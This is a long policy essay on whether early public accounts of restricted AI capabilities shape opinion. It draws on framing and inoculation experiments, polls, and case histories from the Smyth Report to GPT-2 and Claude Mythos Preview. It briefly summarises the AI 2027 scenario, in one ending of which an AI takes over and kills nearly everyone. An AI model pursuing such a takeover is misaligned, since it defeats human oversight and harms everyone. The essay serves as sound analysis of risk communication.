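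Testers could at least build a track record by giving dated probabilities to an outside body, which would publish each one once the capability it concerned was no longer secret. The body would have to publish every forecast it received, because testers who could choose which ones to reveal would be tempted to leave out their mistakes. The record would help people decide which testers to believe next time, but a defender deciding whether to replace an old system this month would still have to trust a tester who can't explain the forecast.

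## Can public understanding of a capability be shaped before it arrives?

A message can change how people judge AI for at least a few minutes, and a warning about misleading arguments can keep working for about three months if researchers keep testing people on it. Nobody seems to have tested whether an early account of an AI capability still influences people months later, when the capability becomes public. So someone who correctly forecasts when a capability will become public may still fail to prepare people for it.

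### How a frame changes an opinion

By making some aspects of a subject stand out, a frame can bring to mind a consideration that someone would otherwise have missed, or make them give more weight to one they already had in mind. Political scientists often describe an opinion as a weighted sum,

opinion = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is how good or bad one consideration makes the subject look, and each w is the weight the person gives that consideration. The weights add up to 1.

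Suppose a reader rates an AI model that finds software flaws at +3 for its usefulness to defenders and −3 for its usefulness to criminals. With equal weights, the reader's overall opinion is 0. An article about repaired browsers might shift the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, which gives +1.2, and an article about ransomware might shift them the other way, which gives −1.2. Neither article has to contain new information. Persuasion by new information changes the ratings instead. If the reader learned that most of the flaws had been fixed, and so rated the usefulness to criminals at −1, the opinion would rise to +1 with equal weights. Most real messages change both the weights and the ratings.

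Framing effects in the laboratory can be very large. In Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment, rewording the options changed the share of subjects who chose the certain one by 50 percentage points. But the question was hypothetical, and the subjects heard nobody argue for the other wording.

### What happens when rivals answer

Experiments on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally tested what happens when people hear competing frames. Competition changed the effects of framing but didn't eliminate them, and the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it. A developer that keeps repeating a weak argument may therefore be less persuasive than a critic with a better one.

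Timing matters too. *Counter-Framing Effects*, by the political scientists Chong and Druckman, reports an experiment over time in which the best way to answer a frame depended on the audience. Under some conditions, people who were motivated to form a strong opinion when they heard the first frame tended to defend that opinion later. In separate experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman found that when opposing messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

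An early explanation of a restricted capability may lose its effect before the capability spreads. GLM-5.3's weights came out about 143 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. If the effect of a message halved every two weeks, less than a thousandth of it would be left after that time. If it halved every three months, about a third would be left. Both rates are invented, since nobody has measured how fast a frame about an AI capability fades, but whether a single early announcement is worth much depends on the actual rate.

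### Warning people about misleading arguments

Another approach, which psychologists call inoculation, is to prepare people for bad arguments instead of giving them a preferred account. Psychologists warn people that someone may try to mislead them, then show them a weak example of the misleading argument and explain what is wrong with it. The alternative is to correct false claims after they spread, but *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* points out that fact checks often miss the most vulnerable people, and that a false claim can stay in memory even after a successful correction.

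For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on a different manipulation technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. The examples were humorous and nonpolitical. In six randomised experiments with more than 6,400 people in total, participants watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented social media posts.

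The researchers measured the effects with Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. In the first five experiments, d for recognising the technique ranged from 0.28 to 0.68. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.68 means that a randomly chosen viewer of the inoculation video has about a 68% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen member of the control group, compared with 50% if the video did nothing. The videos had less effect on which posts people were willing to share, with d ranging from 0.10 to 0.22, and two of those five effects could easily have been due to chance.

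The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within 24 hours, some viewers saw a single headline and had to choose which technique it used. The researchers compared their answers with those of similar users who hadn't seen the advertisement, for a total of 22,632 responses. They measured the difference between the two proportions of correct answers with

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

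The result was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. It corresponds to a gain of at most 4.5 percentage points. About 967,000 people watched one of the videos, so even a gain this small could mean that some 40,000 more people were able to spot a technique the next day. Nobody tested whether they could still do so a month later.

Two studies of inoculation in simulated or actual social media use had different results. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed 2,430 people in Britain real misinformation on an imitation social media platform. Inoculation reduced their engagement with it more than labels marking posts as false did. But in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips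 and colleagues (2025) looked at emotional language and found that inoculation had limited effect. They point out that recognising a technique when a researcher asks about it is different from noticing it unprompted while scrolling.

Other researchers waited longer before testing people. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes research in which inoculation still fully protected people against misinformation about climate change a week later. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, Maertens and colleagues (2021) used a game that taught people to recognise misleading techniques. The effect lasted at least three months when the researchers tested the players regularly, but faded within two months when they didn't. A single warning may therefore wear off before an open substitute for a restricted model appears.

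Inoculating people against manipulation techniques does not require knowing in advance what the misleading claim will be. The public could learn to recognise a false dichotomy before anyone knew whether the next surprising capability would be in hacking or biology. But the manipulative posts used by Roozenbeek and colleagues were not always false, and people who learn to distrust emotional language might also dismiss an accurate warning because it sounds alarming.

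### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that when researchers and companies talk about AI causing human extinction, the public worries less about harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, a second saw five about its immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none.

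The headlines about AI catastrophe made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause one. On a five-point scale, their ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm didn't fall. In the first experiment, those ratings rose by 0.18, and participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

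One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, enough for three or four to appear significant by chance even if none were true. After adjustment for this, the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment showed no such drop.

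This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which reading about extinction immediately makes people care less about bias. But while a person can rate both dangers highly, a legislature with limited time or a research funder with limited money may have to choose between them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* similarly leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Warning about a restricted capability probably won't make ordinary readers indifferent to existing harms, but it might still draw officials away from them.

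### A race, a danger or a shared benefit

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned people to see AI presented as a race between countries, a safety problem or a shared benefit, and then compared their support for policy. The closest is a 2018 survey experiment on messages about an arms race with China. *GovAI's AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes it and concludes that communicating the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. Most of the recent evidence comes from polls and private tests of messages.

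Framing AI as a race with China seems to weaken support for regulation without reversing it. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a partisan group, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred those that allow it. The group reported that the threat of China becoming the world leader could weaken support for limits, but rapid development remained a minority position. *Change Research's Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules even if they might cost the country its lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it.

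Surveys that ask similar questions can give different impressions of public opinion. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a public that cares strongly about staying ahead of China. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that only 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. The surveys used different questions at different times, so the contrast doesn't show that opinion changed. Survey answers also may not predict behaviour. RAND notes that the chat app from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became the most downloaded app on both Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025.

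The clearest recent comparison of question wordings is in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. The lowest figure was for national-security testing of the most capable models, which is a narrower policy than oversight in general, so the 19-point range reflects differences in the policy being proposed as well as in the wording. Support for banning a data centre fell by 19 points when the institute offered mandatory safeguards as an alternative.

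Safety messages motivate people more when they concern people's own lives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that jobs and children motivated people most and existential risk least. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, have trouble imagining exponential growth and don't see where they fit into a story about extinction. They work for advocacy and communications organisations, which have reason to look for messages that mobilise people. Such messages may also fail to inform people about a specific capability. For example, a parent can worry about chatbots at school without having learned anything about installing security updates.

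The evidence on shared benefits is thinner still. *Engagious' AI message testing August 2026 (2026)*, from a consultancy, compared a script in favour of safety with a techno-optimistic one. Respondents didn't believe many of the techno-optimistic script's claims about miraculous improvements in health. But Engagious tested that script as the opposition's case, so it may not have been the best version. A modest claim, for example that an AI model had helped fix 271 flaws in a browser, might have been more believable.

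### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), the philosopher Stephen Cave and the researcher Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race carries its own risks, separate from those of an actual race. They warned that the description could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They also acknowledged that companies were competing for scarce researchers and that countries such as China had announced ambitions to lead.

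A simple example shows how the words could matter. Two developers each choose to be careful or to hurry. A developer gets 4 if both are careful, 3 if it hurries while its rival is careful, 0 if it is careful while its rival hurries, and 2 if both hurry. If it thinks there is a probability q that its rival will hurry, it expects 4(1 − q) from being careful and 3(1 − q) + 2q from hurrying. Hurrying is better when

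3 − q > 4 − 4q, or q > 1/3.

Suppose speeches about a race raise q from 20% to 40%. The developer will now hurry, even though its aims and technology haven't changed. Its rival will notice and hurry too, and both will end up with a payoff of 2 instead of 4. The Paris physicists made a similar mistake in 1939 when they overestimated how many rivals they had.

The argument depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for hurrying while the rival is careful were 5 instead of 3, each developer would do better to hurry whatever it expected the other to do, and race language would not change its choice. People who think AI offers a decisive advantage to whoever gets it first tend to see the situation this way. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's warning matters most where developers would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same.

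*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the race narrative already limits regulation in the United States and leaves international initiatives with little more than statements of principle. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who in 2025 contrasted outracing China in innovation with burdening developers with "European-style regulations". Companies have promoted the same narrative, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That article draws on work with ÓhÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent of the 2018 argument.

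Quotations like these show how politicians justify their positions, but not whether the race frame led them to those positions. A senator who already opposed regulation could have used a different argument. If the frame matters, it may matter more to officials and executives than to voters, most of whom still want rules when pollsters remind them of China. People who accept the frame don't necessarily want to go faster, either. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' test worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

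### What might make an early frame last

The experiments mostly tested a single message on a familiar subject and questioned people immediately afterwards. A restricted capability is unfamiliar, its developer and its critics will both be talking about it, and events will intervene before it reaches the public. The existing results cover only some of the conditions that might help an early frame last in these circumstances.

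| Condition | Status |
|---|---|
| People form a firm opinion when they first hear the frame | Tested on other subjects |
| The argument is strong, not merely frequent | Tested on other subjects |
| People hear a warning about a misleading technique beforehand | Tested on other subjects for up to about three months, with mixed results in social media feeds |
| The subject is so new that the first account supplies the terms | Conjecture |
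| Speakers whom the audience trusts keep repeating the frame | Conjecture for AI capabilities |
| Later events fit the frame | Conjecture |

The first explanation of a new capability may strongly influence people who know nothing about it, because they have few competing considerations in mind, but a second explanation may influence them just as much, since they have no firm opinion to defend. A name for the capability could last longer than an argument about it because, as Entman observed, people who reject a widely accepted term risk losing their audience.

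A frame probably lasts longer when it commits the speaker to fewer guesses, though this is also untested. After the events of October 2026, someone who had spent the summer presenting open-weight models as the main threat to software would have had to explain why closed models found the PHP flaws. Advice to website owners to expect many urgent fixes, and to install them within hours, would have needed little change.

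An experiment could settle some of this. Researchers could randomly assign people to different accounts of a capability that isn't yet public, expose some of them to a rival account later, and question everyone again after three and six months. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

people per group. If half of them dropped out before the last interview, each group would need to start with about 3,100. With three groups, this would be smaller than Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined, though keeping in touch with people for six months costs more than showing them headlines once.

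### Preparing people without manipulating them

Leaving out information about a capability is manipulative when the message works only because the audience doesn't know what was omitted. Choosing what to emphasise isn't manipulative in itself, since every description leaves something out. But a company might truthfully announce that it has discovered 10,000 flaws, without mentioning that it doesn't know how many have been fixed, and rely on people to draw the wrong conclusion.

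An accurate early message might say that a model can turn some known browser flaws into working attacks, that only selected organisations have it, and that a downloadable model could match it within four to eight months, though such estimates have often been wrong. It would then ask people to install updates quickly. The speaker could withhold technical details and explain that this is for safety. A manipulative version would say that hackers will soon be able to empty people's bank accounts. More people might then install the update, but they would have less reason to believe the speaker next time.

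Message testing makes the distinction harder to keep. If an organisation fears catastrophic misuse but campaigns about jobs because jobs test better, everything it says may be true, but its supporters would be backing it for reasons other than its own. They could reasonably feel misled when it asked for limits on publishing model weights instead of protection for workers. Inoculation also makes the distinction harder to keep, because a developer could use it to prepare customers to dismiss accurate criticism. Roozenbeek and colleagues avoided part of this problem by teaching people about manipulation techniques instead of telling them which side to distrust. If a safety campaign taught people to spot false dichotomies, it would have to accept that they might find some in its own material.

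## What happened when insiders described a capability to the public first?

Insiders who describe a capability first usually persuade people that it matters, but have much less influence over what people conclude from it. The US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb lasted best, but the part that lasted was mostly a side effect of secrecy rules.

| Account | What insiders held back | What they wanted people to conclude | What took hold |
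|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth Report, 1945 | How to make the bomb | Citizens should understand atomic energy, and nobody may reveal more | A story about physicists |
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model and its training data | Developers should consider misuse before publishing | The phrase "too dangerous to release", and the practice of releasing in stages |
| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | Methods and expectations inside laboratories | The US must secure its laboratories and stay ahead of China | The race with China, which many officials already believed in |
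| *AI 2027*, 2025 | The same | Racing could end in catastrophe | Awareness of the warning, but not its conclusion |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Access to the model | Defenders need a head start | Belief in the danger, and a dispute over who should have access |

### The Smyth Report

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, kept its work secret until the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Five days later the US government released a technical history of the project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, who chaired Princeton's physics department. Wellerstein (2017) explains in *The Smyth Report* that officials had been preparing to go public since 1944. They also had an AT&T vice-president write President Truman's press release and hired a New York Times reporter to write articles that other newspapers could copy.

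The scientists in charge supported publishing the Smyth Report because they thought citizens needed basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to show about 500,000 workers what they could now discuss, because he feared that secrecy would otherwise collapse through many small leaks. In 1962, Smyth noted with interest in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* that people who wanted to reveal as much as possible and people who wanted to reveal as little as possible had both supported his report.

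Officials also wanted to speak before anyone else. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wrote in his diary on 1 August that the aim was to "backfire reckless statements by independent scientists". He added that he would rather have published nothing if he could have been sure that the scientists would stay quiet (diary entry reproduced in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008).

Written rules allowed Smyth to include a fact only if it helped readers understand the project or was useful to scientists. The fact also had to be harmless in one of several ways, such as when scientists already knew it or a team of 15 in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year. Officials were therefore forecasting how knowledge would spread, since there was little point in withholding what a small team would soon rediscover.

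Basic nuclear physics passed these tests easily, but much of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering did not. In a passage that Wellerstein quotes from *The making of the history of the atomic bomb*, Schwartz (2008) attributes the report's emphasis on physics partly to this and partly to Smyth being a physicist who wrote about what interested him. In August 1944, the physics divisions had only about 20% of the staff at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, while chemistry had 22% and engineering and ordnance had 28%.

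Schwartz argues that later histories adopted this emphasis. Anker (2025), in *General Groves invented the Atomic Bomb, not Oppenheimer*, agrees and sees the 2023 film *Oppenheimer* as the latest retelling. He found 503 entries in the Library of Congress catalogue for Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led Los Alamos, but gave no figure for any of the project's chemists or engineers for comparison.

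Historians might have focused on physics anyway. Wellerstein points out that physicists started the project and that nuclear fission is what makes an atomic bomb different from other weapons. For a time the report was the only detailed account, so it probably strengthened this focus, but nobody can say by how much.

Writers also disagree about whether the report was deceptive. *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (Graham, 2025) argues that the government designed the report to mislead, partly to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. Anker calls it propaganda that presented American bombs as a force for good and drew attention away from their victims. The physicist Frank von Hippel replied to Graham that the information was accurate and that the report's purpose was to show where secrecy began.

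Von Hippel is right that leaving something out isn't the same as inventing it. Smyth even warned in the preface to the report, officially titled *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, that secrecy had affected its content and emphasis. But readers couldn't tell what he had left out, so accurate chapters could still give them a false idea of how the bomb was built. Another historian, Jimena Canales, has suggested that officials played down chemistry so that the public wouldn't associate the bomb with poison gas. Wellerstein found no evidence for this in the archives. He also notes that Smyth had finished the report by 31 July, weeks before the late-August Japanese reports of radiation sickness that alarmed Groves.

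The report at least partly achieved its original aims. It was a bestseller from October 1945 to January 1946, and Smyth doubted that Congress could have debated civilian control of atomic energy with less information. He was judging his own work, but Congress did hold the debate and put a civilian commission in charge. The limits on publication also held for a while. The University of Pennsylvania physicists who had set out to learn how the bomb worked submitted their book in 1946, but security concerns delayed it until 1948. According to a letter published with Graham's article, officials persuaded them to leave out one of the most sensitive parts of the design.

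One attempt to tighten the limits backfired. After the first edition, Groves removed a sentence that hinted at a problem in the reactors that made plutonium. Soviet translators compared the editions, noticed the change, and realized that the sentence mattered.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, but it published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and code. OpenAI said people could use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale, and that it wanted researchers to discuss when to publish such work. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's later report, explains that releasing the versions in stages gave the company time to study the risks and benefits.

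The discussion was largely about OpenAI itself. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reported that this was the first time a major research organisation was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons, and that researchers accused it of a media stunt. The Next Web observed that few outlets covered the research itself, because the decision to withhold the model immediately became the story. Reactions also differed by profession. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine-learning researchers saw the decision as deliberate hype and a threat to scientific openness, while people in AI policy were mostly grateful that someone had started working out rules.

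Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, listed the academic complaints, one of which was that the model was nothing special. The test scores suggest otherwise. Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text by its perplexity,

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A lower score is better. On a test that requires a model to follow a whole passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6, and OpenAI put the previous best at 99, according to The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. The typical probability of the right word had therefore risen from about 1% to about 12%. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't establish that the model was dangerous.

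By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Soon afterwards, two Brown University graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding. They and their colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to reproduce. OpenAI released the full model in November, about nine months after announcing it.

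OpenAI persuaded some developers to hold back models they could have released. Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld their largest models, explicitly following OpenAI's example. The independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he would release a copy of GPT-2 in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

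OpenAI reported with the final release that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Critics could reasonably take this as a sign that the warning had been exaggerated. Supporters could reply that caution had delayed the release by only a few months and that OpenAI had never claimed to be certain. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

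The lack of evidence is less conclusive than it seems, because machine-written text was hard to spot. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose it also judged human text correctly 95% of the time, and that 100 of 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written. It would flag 95 of the machine-written posts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. OpenAI thought a usable detector might need to be at least 99.9% accurate, and acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

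The phrase "too dangerous to release" spread further than OpenAI's more careful wording about GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay that argued for publishing the model, describes a flurry of news stories that described it that way. The practice of releasing models in stages outlasted the argument, and Solaiman wrote in 2023 that some researchers still recommended it. Willison noted that Jack Clark, who had spoken for OpenAI in 2019, still supported in 2024 the original paper's call for governments to monitor AI capabilities. Governments have since set up institutes that do this, though it is unclear whether GPT-2 influenced them.

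### *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*

In 2024 and 2025, former OpenAI employees told the public that many people inside the laboratories believed AI might match human experts within a few years. They did not reveal any models or methods.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on a team at OpenAI that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. His essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, extended two trends. The computing power used for training was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better methods were adding about the same again. Together these come to

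10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10

times as much effective computing power each year, or 10,000 times in four years. Adding the gains from turning chatbots into systems that can act on their own, he concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

Aschenbrenner wanted the US government to treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. He argued that the laboratories had to protect their secrets from China, and that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe. Critics objected that his essay could help start the race it described, and that he had founded an investment firm that stood to gain if people believed AI was progressing rapidly. In his defence, the rivalry already existed, and many people who disagreed with him about China also wanted laboratories to guard their models better.

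Aschenbrenner's essay reached people close to power. Ivanka Trump recommended it publicly in September 2024. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans, which resembled the government project the essay had predicted. But Congress created the commission to study competition with China, and the United States had been restricting chip exports since 2022. Aschenbrenner may have given officials a vivid account of what they already believed, so the later popularity of describing AI development as a race isn't good evidence of his influence.

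*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, offered a similar timetable as a warning. In its story, a fictional American company's AI systems take over more and more of its research while China tries to keep up. In one ending, the company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and humans remain in control, though only a small group holds power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented 2027 as a plausible date, but the title encouraged readers to argue about the year. Some critics, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejected the whole scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI would spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies had, and that governments would have time to adapt.

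The scenario's best-documented reader is Vice-President JD Vance, who told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The warning had reached one of the officials it was most important to persuade, and he took it seriously enough to discuss, but his answer reflected the race framing that the scenario was meant to challenge. In July the administration published its AI policy under the title *Winning the Race*.

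Vance's interview proves that he knew about the scenario, but not that it changed any decision. Proving that it did would require drafts or testimony from officials showing what they had planned before reading it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wanted people to accept that the model was dangerous and that selected defenders should have it first. It also called the model's cyber abilities "another reason" for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*. So Anthropic itself suggested the security framing that officials later used.

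Outside supporters accepted the case for giving defenders a head start, but not all were confident it would work. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* called Anthropic's programme for defenders responsible and necessary but expected attempts to contain the technology to fail. It also said Anthropic had described the model as "literally too powerful to release". The model's documentation said, more drily, that the company had "elected to restrict access". As with GPT-2, the message became more dramatic as other people repeated it.

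Critics called the announcement marketing. They had reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic was giving some of the world's largest companies free credits for a product that would later cost them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June Axios reported that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models. Mowshowitz answered that sceptics should find new flaws of similar severity on a similar budget, rather than rediscover ones Anthropic had already pointed out.

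That is a fair test of whether Anthropic exaggerated, but it can't show the company's motives, since a company can also advertise a real danger. Later evidence partly supports both sides. Independent tests confirmed an unusual skill at writing exploits, but the case for a leap in finding flaws was weaker. If the restriction was only a sales technique, it cost Anthropic months of ordinary sales.

Within days of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about cyber risk. Mowshowitz was glad they acted but thought these were the wrong executives to start with. By late June, leaders of the countries in Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, were warning that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months.

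The US government then took partial control of access. In June it ordered restrictions on exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models until the company added safeguards, according to SC Media. Axios reported that the administration was still debating how Anthropic should release them, while David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, was saying that the United States led China by only six to nine months. The government was treating the models as a national asset by limiting their export, and also as a hazard by making the limit depend on safeguards.

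The order fits Anthropic's claim that the models were dangerous. It also meant that Anthropic no longer decided alone who counted as a trusted defender. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, thought Chinese military hackers must be laughing at Americans for cutting each other off. It is hard to say how much Anthropic's account contributed to the order, because officials had their own briefings and test results, and the company was in a legal battle with the Pentagon.

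In August Z.ai offered a competing account when it announced GLM-5.3, arguing that small defenders should have advanced tools too. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company promised to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to its model. Hugging Face's experience gave the argument some support, since it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack when commercial models refused to help. But attackers could download GLM-5.3 too, and Z.ai was promoting its own product.

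Z.ai copied much of what Anthropic had done but rejected the conclusion. It began with selected partners and promised, in similar language, to widen access responsibly. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, called the plan a kind of Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics". He also said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

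The actions of officials and rivals are the best available evidence of which ideas gained acceptance. They suggest that belief in the danger became widespread, while Anthropic's response to it remained one of several. No survey seems to have asked the same members of the public about Mythos Preview before and after these events, so what ordinary people concluded is largely unknown.

### How often the first account lasted

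The first speaker's interpretation clearly remained dominant in two of the five accounts, the Smyth Report and *Situational Awareness*. But the Smyth Report emphasized physics largely because of decisions about what to keep secret, and Aschenbrenner's readers in Washington were already worried about China. None of the five is a clear case of insiders choosing a new interpretation and persuading most people to keep it.

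Suspicion of OpenAI's motives displaced its message about GPT-2, and rivalry with China displaced the message of *AI 2027*. That rivalry also competed with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, as did the argument about who deserved access. With both *AI 2027* and Mythos Preview, officials could accept that the danger was real and still draw a different conclusion from it. Insiders had more success spreading practices than messages. Other developers copied OpenAI's staged release, and Z.ai copied Anthropic's use of selected partners.

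Five accounts are too few to give a reliable success rate. Even if they were a random sample, two successes out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 5% and 85%. All five are also famous. Insiders have surely published warnings that nobody noticed, and counting those would lower the rate.

Groves could also threaten anyone who revealed more than the Smyth Report did with prosecution under the Espionage Act, so for a time no rival insider could publish a fuller account. No AI company has that advantage. The Brown students released their own GPT-2 in about six months, and Z.ai was presenting a competing model and argument four months after Anthropic's announcement.

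## When do the costs of speaking early outweigh the benefits?

Speaking early about a restricted capability does more harm than good when it helps attackers or rivals more than it helps people prepare. This is most likely when no good defence exists, or when the capability would otherwise have stayed secret for years. If the capability will be public within a year and defences take a long time to build, an early warning can be worth giving even if it does fairly serious harm.

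### What al-Qaeda learned from its enemies' warnings

The best-known example of an attention hazard is an email that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to the head of al-Qaeda's military committee on 15 April 1999. He had been reading about biological weapons, and wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to make. A Wall Street Journal reporter found the email on a computer he had bought in Kabul, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

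Al-Zawahiri may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then the US Secretary of Defense, held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Al-Qaeda started its programme the month after the email, on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

The email doesn't prove that the warnings gave al-Qaeda the ambition to acquire such weapons. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's weapons work to a longstanding desire for them, and bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The warnings may have steered people who already wanted a terrible weapon towards a particular kind, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

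Attention also didn't give al-Qaeda the ability to make these weapons. The first scientist it hired couldn't get the materials he needed, and the group abandoned its laboratory after the US-led intervention in Afghanistan in October 2001. Al-Qaeda's experience therefore contradicted the claim in the warnings that had attracted al-Zawahiri, that these weapons were simple to make. Officials could have asked hospitals to prepare for an attack without making that claim, though they might have found it harder to get funding.

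### Rivals, false alarms and suspicion

Rival developers also learn from an announcement what is possible. OpenAI's announcement of o1 probably helped rivals in this way, though nobody knows how much longer they would have taken without it. Conjecture, an AI safety company that published its internal policy on information hazards, was wary even of smaller hints. It told staff not to tell outsiders that the company was using, or even interested in, a published technique for training models faster.

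A speaker can also lose credibility by giving reasonable warnings. Suppose someone warns about ten dangers over several years, each with an independent 10% chance of causing serious harm. There is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the harms occurs, in which case the audience will probably conclude that the speaker exaggerates. Stating the probability in advance helps a little, but if people listen to a warning and fix the problem in time, no harm follows and the speaker still looks wrong.

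Audiences also have reason to doubt a warning when the speaker profits from being believed, as critics said of OpenAI with GPT-2 and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A warning from an independent tester who warns about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones should raise that estimate to 69%. A warning from a company that would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones should raise it only to 27%. Even if the company is sincere about this model, its warning is weak evidence. The company would do better to let outsiders test the model and publish their own results.

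### What silence costs

While a developer keeps a capability secret, nobody else can prepare for it, and defenders can't get the lost months back. Developers should weigh that loss against the risk of publishing too early. People who argue for caution often point out, correctly, that a silent developer can always speak later but can never take back what it has published.

Silence also makes mistakes harder to correct. If Fermi had published his result on carbon, German physicists could have discovered their own error. His silence was lucky for the Allies, but safety researchers who work in secret can make the same kind of mistake and not notice it for years.

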